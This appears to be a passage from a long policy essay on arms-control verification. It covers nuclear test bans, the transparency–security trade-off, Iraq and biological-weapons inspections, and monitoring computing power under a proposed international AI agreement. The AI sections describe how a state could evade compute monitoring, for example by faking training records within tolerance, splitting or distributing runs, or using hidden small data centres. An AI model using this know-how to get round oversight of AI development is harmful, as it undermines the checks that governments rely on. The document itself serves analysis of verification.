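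Inspections under both quotas also depended on someone first detecting a tremor. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could muffle its seismic signal by a factor of up to about 300. An experiment in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 achieved a factor of about 70. If a muffled test was too faint to record, extra inspections would not have helped, because no one would have known where to send the inspectors.

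The talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two governments could not agree on how to check underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground, so they removed the doubt by leaving those tests out of the ban. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests have taken place since then, most of them underground.

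### Deterrence and false confidence

Supporters of imperfect verification argue that it does not have to catch every cheat to stop most of them. If a violator gains *G* by succeeding and loses *L* by being caught, cheating is a bad bet whenever the chance of detection exceeds

*G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a state would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. In the example at the start of this section, inspectors caught 45 per cent of all violations, more than twice that level.

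This works less well against a violator who can choose the method. A government that has found a method unknown to inspectors faces a much smaller risk of being caught than 45 per cent. But it cannot be sure how small, because it does not know what the inspectors have learned or which of its own scientists may talk. Inspections may therefore deter some violations that inspectors cannot detect.

The Arms Control Association cites Iraq as a dramatic example of deterrence, since Iraq apparently held back from some forbidden programmes for fear that inspectors would catch it. The Association concedes that nobody can measure how strong such deterrence is. Iraq is also unusual because Saddam had a particular reason to fear discovery, as the Survey Group found that his first aim was to end UN sanctions. A state that expects no serious penalty will not fear inspectors much, however good they are,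 and governments have often been slow to act on violations that inspectors reported.

Critics reply that a weak inspection can be worse than none, because governments relax after a clean result. Vice President Dick Cheney warned in August 2002 that inspections in Iraq would bring false comfort, and later called them "at best useless". The calculation partly supports this worry. A government that believes its inspectors know every form of violation will conclude from a clean result that the risk of a violation is 1.1 per cent. If half of all violations take unknown forms, the true figure is 5.8 per cent, about five times as high. If that government then cuts its intelligence budget, it may lose its best chance of learning about the unknown forms.

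Cheney's claim was wrong about Iraq in 2003, where inspectors were looking for known weapons and had good access. The general worry is harder to dismiss, because a minister is more likely to remember that inspectors found nothing than what they could look for. Inspectors can reduce this risk by stating which kinds of violation they could have detected and roughly how often they would have detected them. But they cannot estimate how likely a violation is to take some other form, which the minister also needs to know.

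## What inspection costs science, industry and military secrecy

Inspectors looking for calutrons like Iraq's in a factory can let the owner cover everything smaller than a car, because the huge magnet poles would still be visible. If inspectors do not know what the weapon looks like, they cannot safely let the owner cover anything. They need to see more, and much of what they see will be trade secrets, unpublished research or military weaknesses unrelated to the treaty.

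An instrument that shows only yes or no reveals at most one bit of information per reading. A radiation spectrum with 1,000 channels, each with 16 distinguishable levels, can reveal up to 4,000 bits, some of which may describe how the object works. A yes-or-no reading is enough for inspectors only if they already know what to test for.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms agreements are rare, even though they can give two rivals the same balance of power as an arms race for much less money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspections because access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses, which the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but they reply that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors in.

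In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. An agreement has to meet two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, this means

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheat loses if it is caught or reveals the finished weapon. *G* is what the cheat would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The second condition is that the access needed to reach this τ must not give the monitoring state so large an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces.

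Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 20 per cent chance of success per period, monitoring must detect at least 37.5 per cent of efforts. If the chance is 30 per cent, monitoring must detect at least 71 per cent. If any access that detects more than half of efforts would expose too much, the states can reach an agreement in the first case but not the second.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, states could always find an acceptable agreement, because inspectors free to go anywhere at any time would be certain to detect cheating. This assumes that inspectors recognise what they see. If inspectors looking straight at an unanticipated weapon would recognise it only 30 per cent of the time, no amount of access could raise τ above 30 per cent, which is too low even in the easier case. Full access would then expose all the inspected state's secrets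 without reassuring anyone.

### Palaces, empty stores and a factory gate

In Iraq after 1991, the places inspectors most needed to see also protected Saddam Hussein's life, and Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at such sites. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

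The obstruction was weak evidence of hidden weapons, because a ruler who feared a coup would have obstructed inspectors at his palaces whether or not he had any. American officials nevertheless took it as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is doubtful, because when inspectors returned in 2002, Iraq let them into even a presidential palace without notice, and the United States still invaded.

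Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the yard. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have discovered how little war material it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

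In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. The 1987 treaty instead allowed continuous monitoring at one missile factory on each side. American inspectors at the Soviet factory used a sensor at the exit to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without learning the details of permitted missiles. Engineers could design this sensor because they knew exactly which missile the treaty banned, but it would not have identified an entirely new kind of weapon.

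### Is secrecy really the obstacle?

The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off came up in each of these races, but an agreement might have failed for other reasons too.

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments also negotiate to gain an advantage over rivals. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, so wanting superiority does not by itself rule out a deal. Their answer is less convincing when a government thinks it can win the arms race outright. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of verification matters only once both rivals are open to a deal in principle.

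In *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher (2019) more generally criticizes technical approaches to arms control for neglecting political relations. The missile treaty gives her some support. Soviet leaders dropped their objection to inspections partly because they had come to believe their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The factories held much the same secrets as before, but the leaders valued them less. Vaynman has since given politics more weight. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make agreements possible.

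### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, they learn more about things they aren't there to verify.

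Vaynman and Volpe applied the two variables to 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Several, with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some, often with intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities |
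| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Many, checked from outside or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 | Almost none |

They call the last row the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can move into it. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell a scientific one from a weapon. By the late 1970s, armies and companies both relied on satellites. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible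 to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American spacecraft.

Nuclear technology was also hard to divide into military and civilian, but it had few uses outside power stations and bombs. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but not that they would learn about the rest of the armed forces, because a nuclear power station reveals little about conventional weapons such as tanks.

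In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, but in 1972 they agreed to limit them without inspections. Vaynman's two papers explain the change differently. She and Coe credit better satellites, whereas she and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into underground silos and was building different rockets for space. American intelligence estimates fit the second explanation well. In 1962 analysts had already identified the main Soviet space facilities but noted that military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites as the space programme. By 1971 they could tell the two programmes apart. Better satellites may still have helped.

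The scores depend on judgement, and five cases are weak evidence that any technology is hopeless. States agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, but Vaynman and Volpe still count it as support for their theory because it had no effective verification.

The framework is even harder to apply to unanticipated weapons. Nobody can judge how much a weapon resembles civilian equipment until they know what it looks like. Inspectors have to assume that it may look like anything, so trying to verify that a widely used technology hides no unforeseen weapons starts in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, but concede that this means responding only after damage has occurred.

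### Twenty-one measures for biology

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been arguing since 1991 about whether to create an inspectorate. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts known as VEREX studied 21 possible verification measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as satellite imaging and surveys of scientific publications, while others required inspectors to enter facilities to interview staff, audit records, take samples or examine people's medical condition. The experts concluded that no single measure could determine whether a state was complying, but that some combinations would help.

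Interviews and audits depend least on knowing which germ to look for. An auditor can notice that growth medium is missing, as UNSCOM did in Iraq, without knowing what the laboratory grew in it. But a competitor who saw a company's full records could learn how it makes its products. Sampling can reveal less confidential information if inspectors test only for a few named organisms, but then they will miss a new one.

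Negotiators began work on a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 their chairman's draft provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and five months later it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

Trade secrets were one American concern. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a protein efficiently. An inspector who carried off a few living cells on a swab could grow the strain indefinitely. The draft included protections for confidential information, but American drug companies still opposed routine visits.

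The United States also worried about its biodefence programme. A list of defensive projects could show an enemy which germs a country's vaccines did not yet cover. Six weeks after the American rejection, the press revealed the secret germ plant in Nevada and the copied Soviet bomblet, both of which the government would have had to explain to foreign inspectors.

Export controls divided a different set of countries. Iran and several other developing states saw Western limits on the sale of biological equipment as a breach of the convention's promise of peaceful cooperation, but Western governments refused to lift them. The protocol might have failed over this dispute even if the United States had accepted the inspections. War on the Rocks attributes part of the failure to ordinary politics like this, but argues that the nature of biotechnology made the politics harder.

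American officials said both that the protocol would not catch violators and that it would expose too much. Supporters of the protocol could point out that chemical plants were already being inspected. The two American objections are compatible, because inspectors in a vaccine plant may learn a great deal about the business and still not know whether anyone there is working on a weapon.

### The biological talks in 2025 and 2026

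In 2022, after a 21-year deadlock, the convention's members set up a working group that could discuss verification again. The group works by consensus. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that in February 2026 members still disagreed about whether every verification measure must be legally binding. In August the United States questioned wording on the same point (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

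By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They are further from creating an inspectorate than that figure suggests, because the text on verification deals largely with what future discussions might cover, and their acceptance of each paragraph depends on agreement on the whole report. The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could collapse if delegates fail to agree.

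Meanwhile, on 23 September 2025, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) advised other governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) noted that the president had spent less than two minutes on the subject, and found little substance in what he said.

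AI could help an inspectorate search publications, trade records and satellite images, but companies and laboratories would still have to hand over any confidential data it needed. Developers also have few known biological weapons programmes to train it on. Software that examined the records and showed inspectors only the suspicious ones might expose fewer secrets, but governments would have to trust the software. War on the Rocks points out that better analysis lets the inspecting side infer more secrets from the same data.

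### The exemption for basic research

The IAEA's Additional Protocol requires states to declare research on developing fuel-cycle processes such as enrichment and reprocessing, even if it involves no nuclear material. It exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research", along with work such as medical and agricultural applications.

This spares physicists from reporting every calculation about uranium to an international agency, and governments from deciding which university seminars count as nuclear work. The agency benefits from a reporting requirement that states can realistically meet. It also receives declarations about projects once somebody is trying to build a working process, whereas previously such projects could stay out of its view until nuclear material arrived.

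Because the rule exempts basic research, inspectors may learn late about a new principle. A similar rule would have exempted the basic research that led Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann to discover nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. The exemption does less harm for a new way of enriching uranium, because the duty to declare covers enrichment by any method and begins once scientists move from studying an effect to developing a process that uses it. But the laboratory may look the same before and after that change, and the scientists and their government are the first to judge when it has happened.

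Exempt research often appears in journals anyway, and inspectors can follow it up, as the IAEA did with South Korea's papers on laser separation. The exemption is most dangerous when basic research is secret.

### Bohr's open world and Flerov's missing papers

If everyone could see what everyone else was working on, nobody would need to know in advance what to look for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued in 1946 that no police force could suppress the desire to know, and that a system of control should use that desire. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, went further. In an open letter to the United Nations on 9 June 1950, he proposed that nations give one another full access to information, including about their science and technology. He thought only such openness could create enough confidence to control the new weapons.

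Bohr had put similar ideas to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. They rejected the ideas and ordered checks to make sure he was not leaking secrets to the Russians. His 1950 letter attracted little attention, and the Korean War broke out 16 days later.

Openness would have to be mutual to work as a safeguard, but a closed state would give up more by agreeing to it. A dictatorship that hides its army's weaknesses, or its own unpopularity, would lose much of its protection. Bohr hoped the benefits of cooperation would persuade such states, but he had no way to compel one that refused.

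A halt in open publication can also reveal secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Soviet air force, searched foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to his discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck. He found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret because it had become important, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet effort. American physicists had been withholding papers since 1940. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb, so it is unclear how much Flerov's letter changed.

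Flerov could read something into the silence because the field had been busy. If scientists normally publish an average of *m* papers on a subject in a given period, and do so independently, the chance of seeing none by coincidence is

P(no papers) = e^(−*m*)

The probability that no papers appear by chance is 0.7 per cent when five are expected, but 37 per cent when only one is. A subject so new that hardly anyone has written about it can therefore disappear from the journals unnoticed. A government that knows Flerov inferred secret fission research from the absence of papers can also have its scientists go on publishing harmless ones.

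### The case for publishing less

Both inspectors and rivals can learn from published research. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris reported that a splitting uranium nucleus releases several neutrons, which meant a chain reaction might be possible. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

The following year Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish their finding that very pure graphite absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite that was probably impure, judged it unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany, but German scientists could have learned of their mistake from the American measurement if it had been published.

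In a more recent example from biology, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported in 2001 that adding a single gene to mousepox virus had made it deadly even to many vaccinated mice. Anyone who wanted to defeat a vaccine could learn from the paper. Supporters of limits on publication argue that nobody can take such knowledge back, and that defences may take years to develop. Defenders of publication reply that the result was also a warning, because few inspectors or vaccine makers would have looked for such a virus if the team had kept quiet.

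One compromise is to publish the results but withhold the methods. In late 2011 an American advisory board recommended this for two studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Officials could not find a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them, and both papers came out in revised form in 2012.

For inspectors, the compromise is better than silence. They can start asking questions if they know that a project exists, where it is and roughly what it has achieved. To recognise the product in a sample, however, they may need some of the details that the scientists withheld. The OPCW needed such details to recognise the Novichok agents.

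### Managed access

Inspectors and their hosts can also try to separate the evidence from the secrets at a site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples. It may also limit inspectors to a small number of rooms that they choose at random. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to a violation. The Additional Protocol similarly lets states protect commercial secrets, provided that the IAEA can still carry out the checks it needs.

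Suppose one of the 50 rooms at a site contains a secret laboratory, and inspectors may enter 10 of them. If they know that such a laboratory needs a large ventilation system, they can ask to see the ducts in all 50 rooms and let the owner cover everything else. Without such a clue, they have a 20 per cent chance of entering the right room, and even then the owner may have covered the equipment that would identify the laboratory.

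Owners also have to consider how inspectors might use the information later, because software ten years from now may be able to extract more from a photograph or a set of measurements that looks harmless today. War on the Rocks therefore recommends systems that let the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The same requirement would apply to AI training records.

### Proving a match without revealing the object

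*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes the most ambitious way to separate evidence from secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this protocol, the statement is that a warhead a state wants to dismantle is the same as a reference warhead.

The inspectors fire neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors, which count the neutrons that get through. On their own, the counts would form a picture of the warhead's interior. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to about the same total. If that total is 5,000, the owner preloads 3,800 counts where the warhead should add 1,200, and 2,300 where it should add 2,700.

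Random variation does not reveal the picture either, because the owner also varies the preloads at random, so that the final counts vary around 5,000 by about 71 whatever the object looks like. If a dummy lets 3,100 neutrons through at the first position, the detector there shows 6,900. That is 1,900 above the expected total, or about 27 times the normal variation.

A dishonest owner could preload one set of detectors so that the dummy gives the right total. But the owner has to prepare the sets before knowing which one the inspectors will use on the reference and which on the other object. If they use the altered set on the reference, the total will be wrong, so each test has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the trick. The chance of escaping detection in ten independent tests is 1 in 1,024.

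In 2016 a team that included two of the inventors demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes. Like any template test, it depends on a trusted reference, and a failed test can reveal something about how the inspected object differs from that reference.

The method protects the secret because the owner knows beforehand what a correct result looks like and can calculate the preloads from it. For an unanticipated weapon, there is no reference to measure, so the preloads can't be calculated. Physicists can use neutron counts to test whether two objects are the same, but not whether anything in a building is a weapon.

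A neutral inspectorate can work from a less precise question. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could have wide access and report only whether the state is complying. Its staff could notice violations that nobody had told them to look for, and keep quiet about everything unrelated to compliance. Both sides would have to trust them to do so. UNSCOM was supposed to be this kind of inspectorate, but the CIA used its teams, which gave later governments a reason to refuse one.

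## Monitoring computing power under an AI agreement

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement treat computing power as the common input, as the consultants of 1946 treated uranium. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. An inspector can monitor it without knowing what the finished model will be able to do.

AI developers need advanced chips, data, algorithms and skilled staff. Chips are easier to monitor than data or software because they are physical objects that use a lot of power and that few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy data and software onto a disk and hide it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call chips "the fundamental substrate of AI development". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)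 in California, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training until developers can proceed safely.

### How computing power compares with uranium

A good common input is necessary for every route to a violation, scarce at its source, visible in use, and needed by a violator in larger amounts than civil use would explain. Of these criteria, computing power best meets scarcity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced logic chips. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could watch these few companies much more easily than the hundreds of uranium mines and mills that Melman counted in the United States alone. If monitoring failed, governments could in principle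 stop production altogether.

Large data centres are also visible, because they need a lot of electricity and conspicuous cooling equipment. Small ones look like ordinary buildings.

The need for computing power is less certain than the need for uranium. No law of nature sets how many operations it takes to produce a given ability, and better training methods keep reducing the number. Inspectors who rely on monitoring computing power face the same risk as someone in 1946 who relied on the heavy power use of enrichment plants, which centrifuges later reduced sharply.

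The condition about quantity is the hardest to meet. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. With 10,000 of them, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, so 10,000 is about 0.05 per cent of the stock. An inventory that was wrong by 1 per cent could miss 20 such clusters. Runs of this size are also becoming part of normal business. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

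### Counting chips and declaring a run

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare in advance every training run above 10^26 FLOP. War on the Rocks uses a similar agreement, with no specified limit, as a deliberately demanding test case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such rules into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared uses of computing power are what the developer claims, which is the old problem of correctness, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres, which is the old problem of completeness.

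Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any. From then on, inspectors would register new chips at the factory and track them to a declared site.

Chips could also report their location. A server would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. The signal has to go there and back, and light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can be at most about 600 kilometres away. This would spare inspectors many visits, but if somebody extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place.

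The developer would then declare the run. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. Negotiators would have to settle many details even here. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, for example, and then *N* should count only that part.

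*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) discusses how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. An inspector can test each part of a company's declaration that it will use 30,000 particular chips from March to September and stay below 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but cannot test a promise to develop AI responsibly.

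### Checking the records

During a training run, the developer would keep the code, a list of the training data and regular snapshots of the model's parameters. The data centre would record what its chips did. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

A data centre with 20,000 H100s has 175 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 69 million of them. Inspectors therefore have to verify at least 60 per cent of the hours to rule out a hidden run of that size. The method resembles the material balance that exposed Iraq's germ programme.

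To verify the hours, inspectors could re-run parts of the declared training on other computers and compare the results. Suppose the record has 1,000 stages and the developer has faked 50 of them to cover other work. By the formula the IAEA uses for plutonium containers, inspectors would have to re-run 59 stages to reduce the risk of missing all the fakes to 5 per cent.

As with the containers, this assumes that inspectors recognise a fake when they select one. Baker and colleagues list recognising fakes as an unsolved problem, because a developer could design code and data to pass the test. Chips also round numbers and add them in different orders, so honest results can differ slightly. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to keep false results within that tolerance.

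Another approach is to judge from outside what the chips are doing. Training and answering users' questions use power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a state that was trying to disguise its power use. They see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links between its members but a very slow link to everything else, so it could send out text but could not easily take part in a large training run.

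An update to a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a link limited to 1 megabyte a second would take more than two days, while the same link could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text every second. An inspector could check the limit without reading any code, but compressing the updates or sending them less often would make the limit less effective.

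### What exists and what is still a proposal

Baker and colleagues arrange the methods in six layers: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own once it is fully built. If each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation and their failures were independent, all six would miss it 1.6 per cent of the time.

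That figure is too optimistic for a hidden site. A tap or sensor on a registered machine cannot detect an unregistered chip, and security features help only if the hidden chips have them and somebody can reach those chips. If only the three layers that rely on people work, the chance of a miss rises to 12.5 per cent. Those three may also fail together, since a government that frightens its staff out of contacting a hotline will probably also frighten them before an interview.

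The state of each method, mostly from Scher and Thiergart and from Baker and colleagues, is as follows.

| Method | State | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Could start now | Permission to enter |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Exist in other fields | Evidence of how well they would work here |
| Satellite images and public records | In use for large sites | A way to find small sites |
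| Security features in chips | Ordinary versions in use | Protection against a state that owns the chips |
| Re-running recorded training | Researchers have tried it on small models | A data centre that both sides trust, and defences against faked records |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Proposal using mostly existing technology | Agreed limits and physical monitoring |
| Network taps and sensors designed for inspection | Proposal | Finished designs, manufacturing and tests against attack |

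Progress on the hardware seems to have been slow. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-proof monitoring processor in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, Shih and colleagues sorted the available approaches into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and said the mechanisms still varied in maturity and needed research and testing. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until that work is much further along.

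The study covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips running for months. This protects small companies and universities from inspection, but it also leaves out any project that has learned to work with a few hundred chips, even if all six layers are in place.

### Keeping training records secret

A company that let inspectors copy its snapshots would give away its product. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single commercial disk. The records also contain the company's methods, which a rival could use to train its own models more cheaply. Because the best evidence of compliance is also the company's most valuable secret, the transparency trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is severe.

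Cryptography can protect some of the developer's confidential information. When the developer saves a snapshot of a model during training, its computer can calculate a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file. Inspectors receive only the hash, which reveals practically nothing about the model. If they later want to test that stage of training, the developer brings the file to a data centre that both sides guard, where a computer checks that the file's hash matches the one the inspectors hold. This prevents the developer from substituting a less incriminating file, and the inspectors can test the real one without taking it away.

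Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. This is true for small computations, but proving a whole frontier training run would currently take far more computing than the training itself, so most proposals rely on re-running samples in a trusted building.

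Neither government has such a building, and each would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the building's chips, software or walls. War on the Rocks argues that the problems make one another worse. Protecting secrets leaves some doubt about compliance, domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access, and the extra access exposes more secrets.

### When the same ability needs less computing

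An agreement could handle all of this well and still lose its grip, because a fixed limit on computing does not stay a fixed limit on capability. If developers need *r* times less compute each year for the same result, then a capability that takes *C*₀ today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*^*t*

after *t* years. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now, a fall of 3 times a year brings the requirement to about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a fall of 6 times a year brings it to about 2.8 × 10^24. The table converts these figures into H100s, assuming that a violator is willing to wait 290 days and that each chip needs about a kilowatt, including cooling.

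| | Compute for the same capability | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| In two years, falling 3 times a year | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,100 | 1.1 megawatts |
| In two years, falling 6 times a year | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 280 | 0.3 megawatts |

A load of 0.3 megawatts is about what a large supermarket draws. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a violator who had them would need even less power.

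Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but the accounts would have to be much more exact. In the data centre with 20,000 chips, inspectors would have to verify 96 per cent of the hours at the slower rate and 99 per cent at the faster one, up from 60 per cent. Governments would also have to act quickly. States took 826 days from the Salisbury attack to bring the Novichok agents under the chemical schedules. In that time, the compute needed for the same capability would fall by a factor of 12 at the slower rate and 58 at the faster one.

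Researchers disagree about how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. In 2024 a group including Anson Ho and Tamay Besiroglu analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Some later estimates based on benchmark scores have been higher, at around a factor of 6 a year or more.

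In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged the idea of a single rate of progress. They tested individual improvements in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the estimated progress. They attributed much of the rest to a change in model design whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, and concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than large ones. If they are right, a small secret project would gain less than the average rate suggests. But if the project were trying to catch up with existing models, it could copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models, which the first developers to reach that level could not do.

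The disagreement matters for planning inspections. The number of chips needed drops tenfold in about 25 months if it falls by a factor of 3 each year, and in about 15 months if it falls by a factor of 6.

### Scattered training and later improvements

Improvements in distributed training also make the limit harder to enforce. In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one building exchange updates over very fast links after almost every step. In newer methods, each group of chips works alone for many steps and then exchanges a smaller update with the others, so the groups can be in different cities. This usually wastes some computing, but a violator might accept that to avoid having a single large site. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres, since several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could do a large training run together.

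A model can also become more capable after the main training run. Developers can train it further on particular skills, give it tools such as a web browser, let it work longer on each problem, or run many copies that divide up a task. Some of these steps use far less computing power than the original run, and a limit on the main run would not cover any of them. A developer could also split one run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into two of 6 × 10^25 to stay under the limit, unless the treaty added them together.

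Once a company has published the parameters of a large model, anyone can download it and train it further. The company's declaration would include the original 10^26 operations, but the later training could be too small to declare. The uranium plan did not have this problem, because enriched uranium cannot be copied. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may also have to cover further training and everyday use. Inspectors would then have to monitor far more of the world's computing, including much ordinary business.

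### Hidden data centres

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because distributed training makes any single building less important. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion after examining eight proposals for international agreements. They found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already under control, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violators need fewer chips.

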